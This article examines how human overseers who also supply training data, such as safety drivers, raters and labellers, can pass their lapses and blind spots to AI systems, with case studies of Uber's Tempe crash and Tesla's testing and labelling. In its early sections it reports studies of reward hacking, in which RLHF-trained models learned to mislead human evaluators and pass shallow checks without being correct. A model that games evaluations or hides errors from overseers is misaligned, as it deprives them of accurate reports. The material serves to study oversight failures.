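# Conflicts when human overseers also generate the training data

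## What happens when one person both supervises an AI and teaches it

In many AI systems, the person who watches the system and corrects its mistakes also supplies the data it learns from. A self-driving test car, for example, carries a safety driver who takes control when the software goes wrong. If the car drifts towards a ditch, the driver grabs the wheel and prevents a crash. The car's computer may also record the driver's steering, along with the camera images from that moment, as an example of how to drive.

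In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used this arrangement to train a small electric car. The car practised on a 250-metre stretch of road, and its score for each attempt was the distance it covered before the safety driver took over. The driver's interventions therefore both kept the car on the road and determined its score.

The overseer is the person who monitors an AI system and can stop, correct or reject what it does. A learning signal is any record that developers use to change the model, such as a demonstration, a label, a rating, an approval or a takeover (when the overseer takes control or blocks an action). An overseer has a dual role when their actions are also the learning signal. People who rate a chatbot's answers can have this role, as can programmers who approve a coding agent's changes, doctors who correct a diagnostic model, and ordinary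 car owners. According to Axios' *How to train a self-driving car*, Tesla said in 2019 that it collected data from 425,000 customers' cars and that its system learned every time a driver intervened.

*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one operator supervises and teaches a robot at the same time. The operator watches a pair of robot arms fold a towel, takes over when they get stuck, and confirms at the end whether the task succeeded. The software trains only on the confirmed successes, during the session, and produces an updated model after every five. The operator therefore decides what the robot does now and which attempts it learns from, and so influences how it behaves later in the same hour.

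Developers have one person do both jobs because the overseer has to be there anyway and because the corrections fall where the model fails. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that a learner's own mistakes lead it into situations that clean demonstrations never contain, where it makes more mistakes. Nobody can demonstrate every situation, so teachers have to concentrate on the ones the learner reaches. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, adds that such corrections reduce the need for complete demonstrations. *AutoIntervene* (2026) provides some direct evidence for this. In its comparison across seven robot tasks, targeted takeovers improved the robots more than additional full demonstrations did.

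### How the overseer's actions change the model

A policy is the learned rule by which a system chooses its next action. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) separate execution from training. A takeover during execution changes what the system does at that moment but not its policy. The policy changes only when a training process uses the record of the takeover to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. An overseer who takes control is usually thinking about the next few seconds, not the training run.

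Imitation learning is the most direct way to turn such records into behaviour. Developers collect pairs of situations and actions from a person, then train the policy to minimise the total difference between its actions and the person's in those situations. In its basic form, the method treats whatever the person did as the target and has no separate measure of whether an action was good.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots. Developers first fine-tune a language model on selected prompts and responses. Human raters then mark which of two responses they prefer, and developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, that can score any response. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses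 that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, which only approximate what the developers want. This leaves room for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without serving the score's purpose. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from programming. Student reviewers usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a coding model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. Reviewers then approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, while the share of correct programs barely rose.

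### Three records, and how each can mislead

A log of a supervised session shows when the overseer acted, what they did, and when they did nothing. Training methods can use all three.

A takeover can be a sign that the system has just done something wrong, and some methods use its timing as a training signal. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one earlier method that turns the start of a takeover into a negative reward, and another that treats takeovers both as corrections to copy and as evidence of how far the person trusts the robot. But people also take over for reasons unrelated to the system's performance. In the experiment by Kendall and colleagues, attempts sometimes had to end because other motorists wanted to use the road, although the car had done nothing wrong. The researchers gave the safety driver an "undo" command that deleted the attempt and restored the earlier model; without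 it, the car would have received a low score because another motorist had arrived.

A person's actions during a takeover can also be poor training data, especially at the beginning and the end. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers training across 96 robots, filters out actions around the switch to human control because operators hesitate or move the controls abruptly. *AutoIntervene* points out that an operator who hands control back late records a stretch the policy could already manage, which dilutes the correction. *ROVE* (2026) assumes that human takeovers of humanoid robots vary in quality.

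Non-intervention, a stretch in which the overseer lets the system continue, is even harder to interpret. The overseer may approve of what the system is doing, but they may also be looking elsewhere or waiting to see whether it recovers. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) tested a method that treats most non-intervention as approval. Their data came from people who supervised a simulated car and often took over late, partly because the researchers asked them to. On a busy highway, the resulting policy ended every run early, after about 130 units of distance. A method that learned only from the people's own actions reached about 510 units, though it also ended 85% of its runs early. The harm depended on the task, since the two methods did about equally well at a simulated roundabout and a simulated intersection.

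### Five routes from the person to the model

An overseer's habits and limitations can reach the model in five ways.

- Habits of timing: an overseer who always steps in just before a robot hits a tree teaches it to avoid trees, and may never teach it to stay on the path. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated humanoid with a software expert in place of a person, and the policy averaged 2.14 failures after prompt takeovers and 6.69 after late ones.

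- Lapses from fatigue: a tired overseer misses faults that they would catch when fresh, and the log then shows approval. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained strain could also push many raters' preferences in the same direction, but this is a hypothesis that they have not yet tested on real ratings.

- Rule-breaking: a safety driver who habitually speeds supplies examples of speeding, and plain imitation learning copies them along with everything else. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) warns in general terms that agents will reproduce the biases of the people who supervise them, without documenting a case of this kind.

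- The model adapts to what the overseer notices: training rewards whatever gets past the overseer, so errors can persist where the overseer does not look. When Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to check answers about a long text, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% before RLHF to 65.1% after it.

- The model's suggestion shapes the overseer's judgment: people who see the model's answer first tend to adopt it, and *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. In an experiment with 410 annotators by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, majority decisions included 40% of the AI's labels when people worked alone and 81–87% when they saw its suggestions.

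Adaptation and suggestion can form a loop in which the model changes what the person sees or believes, and the person's reaction then becomes training data for the model.

### A shared blind spot

These problems are harder to detect when the overseer who trained the model also checks the result, because the overseer misses the same kinds of error both times.

A hypothetical driving model has 1,000 faults. In 700 it drifts out of the lane, and in the other 300 it follows the car ahead too closely. The overseer notices every case of drifting but never notices the close following, because they drive that way themselves and regard it as normal. The developers then train the model on the overseer's corrections. For simplicity, this example assumes that the training removes all the drifting and leaves the close following unchanged.

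The same overseer tests the new model and finds none of its 300 remaining faults. An independent checker, whose judgments were not used in the training data and who misses 30% of faults at random, finds about 210.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faults present | 1,000 | 300 |
| Faults the overseer finds | 700 | 0 |
| Faults the independent checker finds | about 700 | about 210 |

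Before training, the overseer and the checker each find about 700 faults in 1,000, so a manager comparing their hit rates would have no reason to prefer either. Training then removes exactly the faults that the overseer can see. The checker is no more careful than the overseer but misses different faults, and so can still find some of those that remain.

A miss rate of 30% is not extreme. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which human evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. The robotaxi company Waymo also recognises the general problem. It runs a separate AI critic to examine its driving software, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without one the software risks "grading its own homework".

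Schroeder and colleagues measured something close to the last column of the table. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of .47 when compared with labels from unaided people. Although the model had not improved, the same labels scored .79 when compared with labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

Real training is more complicated than the 1,000-fault example. Correcting type A faults might also remove some type B faults if the two have a common cause, or it might equally make type B more common. Wen and colleagues trained a coding model that made fewer of the errors people typically check for, but its programs were hardly more likely to be correct, which suggests that other errors had taken their place.

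### Random misses and systematic ones

An overseer who misses 30% of faults at random does much less lasting damage. Suppose each fault keeps recurring until someone corrects it, and has a 30% chance of escaping notice each time. About 300 of the 1,000 faults survive the first round of corrections, 90 survive the second and 27 survive the third. With the type B blind spot, 300 remain after every round.

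Ratings behave similarly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test with 300,000 preference labels, 33.6% of them reversed at random. Learning followed the same trend as with clean labels, although the researchers think the noise takes more comparisons to average out. Random errors can still weaken a reward model. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), swapping about a sixth of the labels at random was enough to halve the gap between a small reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while a larger model took about a third.

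Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk express the difference between random and systematic error in a short formula. Let p₀ be the probability that raters in their normal state prefer one answer to another. Let f be the share of ratings that come from people in an altered state, such as exhaustion, and δ the average amount by which that state shifts their preference. The preference in the combined data is then

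p₀ + fδ.

If the errors are random, they cancel out, so δ is zero and the average stays at p₀. If a fifth of the ratings shift upward by 15 percentage points, an average of 50% becomes 53%. (These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in real rating work.) The formula does not include the number of ratings, so collecting ten times as many would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the bias.

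Simulations give similar but less clear results. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports that models trained on simulated ratings still explained more than half of the variation in preferences when 30% of the ratings contained random noise. The figure fell below 40% when half of the ratings were systematically distorted, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the share of affected ratings differed.

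Part of the explanation may be that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, as Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. Scattered mistakes follow no simple rule, so a model with good prior knowledge may ignore them and learn what the overseer meant. But systematic mistakes often follow a simple rule, such as "agree with the user", and a model that adopts the rule fits its training data better.

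Adding overseers helps only if they miss different things. Raters who share a blind spot will agree on the same wrong labels, so a quality check that looks for disagreement won't catch them.

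## Uber's test car in Tempe: one operator for safety and data

Companies that test self-driving cars have usually put two people in the front seats. One sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes over when necessary. The other, with a laptop, monitors the car's computer and annotates the drive. According to Axios' *Regulating the humans behind the wheels of autonomous vehicles*, companies usually limit time in the driver's seat to about two hours, and the two often swap jobs.

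The second person mainly collects data but also makes the car safer. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* explains that this person looks up at the road fairly often and can shout if something urgent happens while the driver glances away. The work is also less boring with a colleague, so the driver is less likely to stop paying attention altogether.

In autumn 2017, Uber began running test cars with only one operator inside. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the crash and the decisions that left one person responsible for both safety and data.

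### From two operators to one

The person in the passenger seat, whom Uber called an "event tagger", used a laptop to follow the car's path and annotate unusual events on the road or unexpected actions by the software. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that this person identified abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the operations centre. In Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, employees said that the second person also identified objects on the road when the car prompted them to. They said that one person had to do the entire job after Uber removed the second person.

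The NTSB dates the change to one operator to September and October 2017, after Uber fitted a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. The operator could use the tablet to tag three kinds of event: something of interest outside, such as a stopped school bus; an unusual action by the driving software; or a problem with equipment in the car. Tagging took only one or two touches while the car was moving. After a takeover, two icons appeared for ten seconds, and Uber told operators to press one if possible: "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous, or "Autonomy" if it had not. The same person therefore decided when to take over and labelled the takeover afterwards.

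Uber told the NTSB that it switched to single operators because the tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person and because the switch let it run more cars. Uber's Sarah Abboud told the Pittsburgh broadcaster WESA that the company was building cars every day and wanted to spread its existing operators across them "rather than hiring on a ton more". She said this was not a safety hazard, because operators went through rigorous training. Uber still used two people to test new hardware or software configurations.

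Fortune (2018), citing The New York Times, reported that some employees had safety concerns about the change. Jalopnik's *Almost Everyone Uses Two People For Testing Autonomous Cars Except Uber* reported that most companies still used two-person teams, and Claims Journal (2018) named Zoox and Argo AI among them. Richard Wallace, an analyst at the Center for Automotive Research, told Claims Journal that one person was "clearly cheaper" and that the job was fairly dull most of the time.

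According to FreightWaves' *Should Uber get out of Waymo's way and let the grown-ups develop*, Uber claimed that removing the second operator had reduced only data-gathering, not safety. But that operator's duties had included spotting abnormal driving as well as tagging events, so data-gathering and safety were never fully separate. The NTSB concluded that the second operator had added a layer of safety, because they could notice hazards and their presence reminded the driver to do their job. It also found that the remaining operator had more to do than before, because they now had to look away from the road to tag events.

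### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's sensor data and cameras, one of which faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
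| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in its path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, fully in its path; can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
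| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel, which switches off the self-driving system |
| 0.7 after impact | Travels at 37 mph | Brakes |

The software detected Herzberg early but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Its design also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

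Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hardest braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a collision after the delay, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

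These decisions left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash, but the operator had about one second.

### The phone, not the tablet

The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet moments before the crash, but its records showed that she had last touched it more than 19 minutes earlier, when the self-driving system disengaged and she tagged the event. Her account, if true, would have made Tempe a direct example of data collection distracting an overseer. Records from the streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing for the whole trip. The NTSB therefore concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone.

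The crash, then, is not evidence that tagging caused the lapse. But by combining the jobs, Uber lost a second person who might have seen the pedestrian or objected to the operator's phone use. Nobody can say whether that person would have prevented the crash.

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes. Video shows that the operator spent 34% of that time, almost 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. In roughly the last three minutes she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, on the same section of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

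### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

The NTSB called this prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, usually because it rarely fails. It cited studies from other fields that found complacency in a simulated industrial monitoring task (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) and in air traffic control (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2001). It also cited Davies and Parasuraman (1982), which indicated that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

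It is harder to know what the operator was thinking. She started the programme before the car reached the public road, so her attention did not simply drift as the drive went on. She also broke a rule she had learned in training. But she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which may have made using the phone seem safe.

*Safety Drivers for Robocars* suggests that there may be a "valley of danger", in which a car is good enough to make its driver complacent but not good enough to drive without one. A rough example shows how this could happen. If a car needs help every 13 miles, reportedly the figure at Uber, and its operator misses one in 1,000 of those occasions, the car fails to get the help it needs once every 13,000 miles. If the software improves so that the car needs help only every 130 miles, but the operator relaxes and misses one occasion in 50, the car fails to get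 help once every 6,500 miles, twice as often as before.

A colleague who caught half of the operator's misses would bring the figure back to 13,000 miles, but would not have helped much if they had been watching the television programme too. The miss rates here are invented, since nobody has published them for Uber's operators.

### What Uber could have checked

Uber could have found out about the operator's phone use without a second operator, because it had a camera pointed at the driver's seat. Its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a test car. But supervisors rarely looked at the video, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even with these occasional checks, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and gave the other nine more training.

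The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash. No colleague had ever reported her, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The company encouraged operators to report each other's violations, but this is much less likely to work when each is alone in a car.

Fortune (2018) reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving division, had also emailed executives a warning about its safety culture days before the crash. Two former operators told CityLab (2018) that working conditions had led to fatigue and dangerous temptations. Uber had fired both, one for using his phone in a moving car, so they may not be impartial. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue as a factor in the Tempe crash.

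Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It went back to two people per car. The person in the driver's seat now only watched the road and took over when needed, while the person in the passenger seat did the tagging and also watched the road. When the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and reported it to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and made its operational safety team independent of the people developing and testing the software.

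The NTSB said that the second operator and the new monitoring began to address the oversight failures. Green points out in *Death By Uber 1* that the operator faced charges while Uber escaped liability.

### How unwatched driving looks in the log

Uber's operators collected data that its engineers used to improve the software. The NTSB does not describe any automatic training on takeovers or on stretches of driving without them, so there is no evidence that this operator's inattention affected the driving model. But the agency's timeline shows what could go wrong if a developer trained a model that way.

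In the 26.5 seconds on the first lap, a car traveling at the road's 45 mph speed limit would cover about a third of a mile. The operator did not intervene, so a log of takeovers and tags would look the same as if she had watched the whole stretch and been satisfied with the driving. A training method that treats non-intervention as approval, like the one Zhu and colleagues tested, would count it as good driving. Only the video of the operator could show whether she was watching.

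The takeover would also be misleading. It came 0.02 seconds before impact, so a method that uses the timing of takeovers to locate mistakes would place the mistake there and might treat the previous five and a half seconds of misclassification as acceptable. Engineers would probably correct that after a fatal crash. But if the pedestrian had stepped back in time, the car would have driven past, the operator might never have looked up, and the trip would have been logged as uneventful.

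Uber's fleet was covering 80,000 miles a week in January 2018, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Nearing Self-Driving Cars Without Human Backup Driver* (2018). If the cars needed help every 13 miles, operators would have to step in about 6,000 times a week. If they missed 1% of those times, the log would record about 60 mistakes a week as approved driving.

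## Tesla: late takeovers and ignored road signs

In the Tempe crash, the operator took over late because they were not watching the road. Tesla trained some test drivers to take over late so its engineers could see what the software would do if nobody stopped it. Former employees say the company also told some of the people who label its driving videos to ignore certain road signs.

Tesla's driver-assistance system comes in a basic version, Autopilot, and a more advanced one, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns. Despite the name, the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for obeying traffic law. Tesla sells FSD to the public, so most of the people who oversee it are customers.

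### Test drivers who waited

*Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) summarises a Business Insider report on Project Rodeo, a group of Tesla test drivers who push the software to its limits on public roads. Business Insider interviewed nine current and former Project Rodeo drivers and three Autopilot engineers, most of them anonymously.

Drivers on the "critical intervention" team let the software drive and took over only to prevent a collision. Until then, the car might run a red light, cross a double yellow line, ignore a stop sign or exceed the speed limit. When drivers took over because a situation made them uncomfortable, supervisors told them they had acted too soon. Drivers on other Project Rodeo teams also felt pressure, believing they had to let risky situations continue, or sometimes create them, to keep their jobs.

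John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst, said nobody had told him to break the law deliberately, but it was strongly implied. He was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard. Another former tester said his car lunged at a cyclist and came within three feet of him before the tester hit the brakes. The cyclist jumped off his bike in terror, but the trainer in the car was pleased and called the late reaction "perfect".

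A former engineer explained that the team wanted to know what had led the car to a decision, and that drivers who kept "intervening too early" cut the recording off before it showed this. Another compared drivers who took over early to parents who never let go of a child's bike.

Tesla also had a "golden manual" team, which drove by the book with all driver assistance switched off. Its recordings could serve as examples of lawful driving, with no software errors or sudden grabs at the wheel. Tesla had therefore partly separated demonstrating good driving from finding where the software failed. But the critical intervention drivers still had two jobs, because they were the only safeguard against the car hitting a cyclist, and their supervisors also judged them on the recordings they brought back.

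None of the people Business Insider interviewed had been in an FSD-related crash, but with so few drivers, this is weak evidence of how dangerous the work was.

### One takeover, two purposes

No single moment suits both jobs. For example, if a car is travelling at 30 mph towards a red light and the software has not started to brake, a gentle stop has to begin about 30 metres before the line. An emergency stop on a dry road can begin as late as 11 metres before it. The car travels between those two points in about 1.4 seconds.

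| | Driver brakes at 30 metres | Driver brakes at 11 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of stop | Gentle | Emergency |
| Result if the driver is half a second late | A firmer stop, still before the line | The car stops almost 7 metres past the line |
| Does the recording show that the software failed? | No, it might have braked a moment later | Yes, almost certainly |
| Value as an example of how to stop | Good | Poor |

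The engineers learn more from the late takeover than from the early one, but the late takeover is more dangerous for everybody on the road. It is also a bad demonstration and would mislead any training method that uses the timing of a takeover to locate the mistake.

According to the interviews, engineers studied the recordings of these drivers to diagnose faults. The interviews do not show that Tesla trained its software to copy the drivers. A late takeover is useful for diagnosis as long as the engineers know that the driver was waiting on purpose, which they could not tell from the log alone.

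Engineers could also ask drivers to take over early and then simulate what the software would have done next. This is safer, but the result depends on how well the simulation predicts what other road users would do, such as whether the cyclist would have swerved or stopped. Engineers could also test on closed tracks. Braga reports that Cruise and Waymo, then competitors of Tesla, said they tested rigorously in controlled environments or that their systems were "fundamentally different" from Tesla's.

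### Labellers and the "No Turn on Red" sign

Tesla's labellers sit in offices and watch clips from customers' cars. They mark lane lines, kerbs, signs and other things the software needs to recognise. The software learns from their labels, but the labellers see the clips afterwards and cannot stop the car.

Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former labellers for a separate report in 2024, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. In a passage quoted by Quartz, seven workers said that Tesla sometimes took a relaxed view of traffic rules, and some said that Tesla had told them to ignore "No Turn on Red" or "No U-Turn" signs so that the system would not learn to obey them. One former worker thought the aim was to make the car "drive like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules". Neither article quotes a manager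 who confirmed that this was the aim.

An instruction like this could matter even if the drivers in the clips behave well. Suppose Tesla has 10,000 clips of cars waiting to turn right at a red light, where the law normally allows this after a full stop. In 1,000 of the clips a sign forbids the turn, and 900 of those drivers obey it. The other 9,000 clips have no sign, and 8,000 of those drivers turn. If labellers mark the signs, a model can learn that people turn only 10% of the time when one is present. If labellers leave the signs out, all the clips look alike, so the model learns that people turn 81% of the time and can't learn from the 900 drivers who obeyed the sign.

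This example assumes that the model needs labels to detect the sign. A network that learns directly from camera images could learn that drivers tend to wait when the sign is there. The missing labels would then do less harm, and the drivers' habits would matter more. It is unclear from the interviews which description fits Tesla's software, or whether a version trained under this instruction ever reached customers.

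Labellers also had little time to think about difficult cases. A single batch could include clips from several countries with different road rules. Quartz reports that one software system set how long each clip should take, and that workers who were consistently slower risked a poor performance review. Another system tracked how long they were active in the labelling program, with a daily minimum of five to seven and a half hours depending on their level. Some workers told Business Insider that they could lose their jobs for falling five minutes short.

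### A violation that Tesla programmed

A car can also break a traffic rule because someone programmed it to. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a "rolling stop" function that let cars pass through all-way-stop intersections at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. Tesla introduced it in October 2020.

The function worked only if the driver had enabled it in the settings, every road at the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, the car came to a complete stop. The Drive reports that drivers who chose the "Average" or "Assertive" driving profile saw a notice that the car "may perform rolling stops".

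In January 2022, after two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 cars. It disabled the function with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal (2022) reported.

The rolling stop probably imitated a human habit, but Tesla's engineers had programmed it as a rule, so they knew exactly when the car would do it and could switch it off. Developers can't switch off a learned habit this way. They have to discover that the model has it, which may take many miles of testing, then either change the training data and retrain the model or add a programmed rule that overrides the habit. They also have to check that the fix hasn't made something else worse.

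A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD. Fortune (2023) reported that the cars could act unsafely around intersections, for example by going straight from a turn-only lane or not stopping completely. The incomplete stops resemble the rolling stop, but they could have come from programming, training data or plain error.

### Asking customers why they took over

Customers also sometimes take over when the software has done nothing wrong. Wheelfront gives the example of an owner who takes control to back into the driveway so the car is closer to the charger.

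Since late April 2026, Tesla has required drivers to give a reason when they take over from Full Self-Driving. According to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’*, an earlier prompt disappeared after a few seconds if the driver ignored it, but the new one stays on the screen until the driver picks a category or records a voice message. The first version offered "Preference", "Comfort", "Critical" and "Other". Tesla replaced "Other" with "Navigation" after owners complained that they had no good way to report a bad route, and later changed "Comfort" to "Discomfort".

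In principle, these categories solve the driveway problem. Engineers could set aside takeovers marked "Preference", send those marked "Navigation" to the people who work on routes, and look first at the ones marked "Critical". Uber's operators had a similar choice between two icons after a takeover, but they were trained employees. Tesla is asking its customers, many of whom just want to dismiss the prompt.

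Some of them tap any option to clear the screen, according to Electrek. Others press the microphone button twice, which sends an empty voice message. Random answers could spoil the most important category quickly, because critical takeovers are presumably rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 takeovers are truly critical and that drivers answer one in five prompts at random. Tesla would receive 130 reports marked "Critical", and 45 of them would be wrong. (The figures are invented, since Tesla has not published its own.)

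The prompt also created a safety problem because it appears just after a takeover, when the driver most needs to look at the road. Early versions blocked the navigation and climate controls. Tesla then made the menu smaller, and Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) quotes a tester who liked being able to answer it later. Answering later is safer, but drivers may remember less clearly why they took over.

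Better answers would still leave two gaps. A driver who marks a takeover as "Critical" reports that the situation was dangerous, but not when the software began to go wrong. The prompt also appears only after a takeover, so if FSD drives at 45 mph in a 35 mph zone and the driver is happy with that, Tesla asks nothing. A driver who finds the speed limit too slow might take over to go faster and choose "Preference" or "Discomfort". If Tesla trained on that answer, the software would become more likely to speed.

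Tesla has some information about drivers who do not intervene, because a camera inside the car monitors their attention. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European regulators, covers 513 million lane changes that FSD made in North America. In 2.5% of them, the car had warned the driver about distraction in the previous seven seconds. Tesla could use such records to discard driving data from periods when the driver was not watching. But the warnings reflect only the inattention that the system detects, and a fully attentive driver may still approve of speeding.

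### What the labellers saw

In May 2026, Reuters published an investigation based on interviews with nine former labellers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. The labellers had annotated videos of good and bad driving by FSD and reported problems to engineers. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

Two former employees said they had seen clips of drivers taking over at the last second after FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. The account does not say whether the drivers were customers or test drivers, or why they waited. They may have been distracted or expected the car to brake.

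Of the violations described in the interviews, speeding came closest to being tolerated by everybody. Five former employees said clips regularly showed FSD speeding, and that engineers and others higher up treated this as a low priority. One said cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max". Another had seen a car going 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

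The labellers noticed the speeding, so they did not share a blind spot with the drivers and engineers, but they had no power to decide what Tesla would fix. An independent check helps only if somebody acts on what it finds. The speeding in those clips may also have come from the "Mad Max" setting as much as from anything the model learned by imitation, because a driver who chooses an aggressive mode is asking for faster driving.

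Publicity strongly influenced which faults received attention. Four former employees told Reuters that managers often started new labelling projects after news reports or social media posts showed FSD making a mistake. One such project, on railway crossings, followed reports that cars had failed to stop at them. Similarly, InsideEVs describes an earlier Business Insider report in which workers said Tesla had told them to prioritize flaws experienced by Musk and by people who post videos of their drives. A fault that frightens a passenger on camera may therefore get fixed sooner than one that most drivers regard as normal.

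Two large screens in Tesla's Utah labelling office showed how far FSD travelled between driver interventions. One former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Even a steady rise would be hard to interpret, because the figure depends on the drivers as well as the software. Suppose cautious drivers take over ten times in 1,000 miles, or once every 100 miles. If they wait a little longer and the software recovers by itself in five of those cases, the figure doubles to 200 miles without any change to the software.

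### The investigation into traffic violations

Test drivers and labellers have described how Tesla collected its data. To link their accounts to FSD's behaviour on the road, someone would have to trace a particular violation back to that data. The most relevant official inquiry is NHTSA's investigation PE25012 into traffic violations by cars using FSD.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that the agency opened the case on 7 October 2025. The case covers about 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most reports involved cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of these cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands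 that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

By 3 December 2025 the total had reached 80, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In this letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its own tests, its software changes and its view of the causes. For each crash, the agency wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including whether the system had classified the driver as attentive. It also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time.

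Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but the company asked for more time. It still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could process about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA later extended the deadline for documents on Tesla's tests and software changes to 13 April, and the deadline for the crash accounts to 17 April.

In early September, Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) reported that the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an NHTSA defect investigation, and that the agency had not ordered a recall. Electrek reported that a separate FSD investigation, into crashes in poor visibility, had moved to the more advanced engineering stage in March. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn from redacted federal crash records.

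NHTSA does not trace any violation to training data in either document. It did not ask Tesla how the company selects driving examples or instructs its labellers, although Tesla could mention either when it explains the causes.

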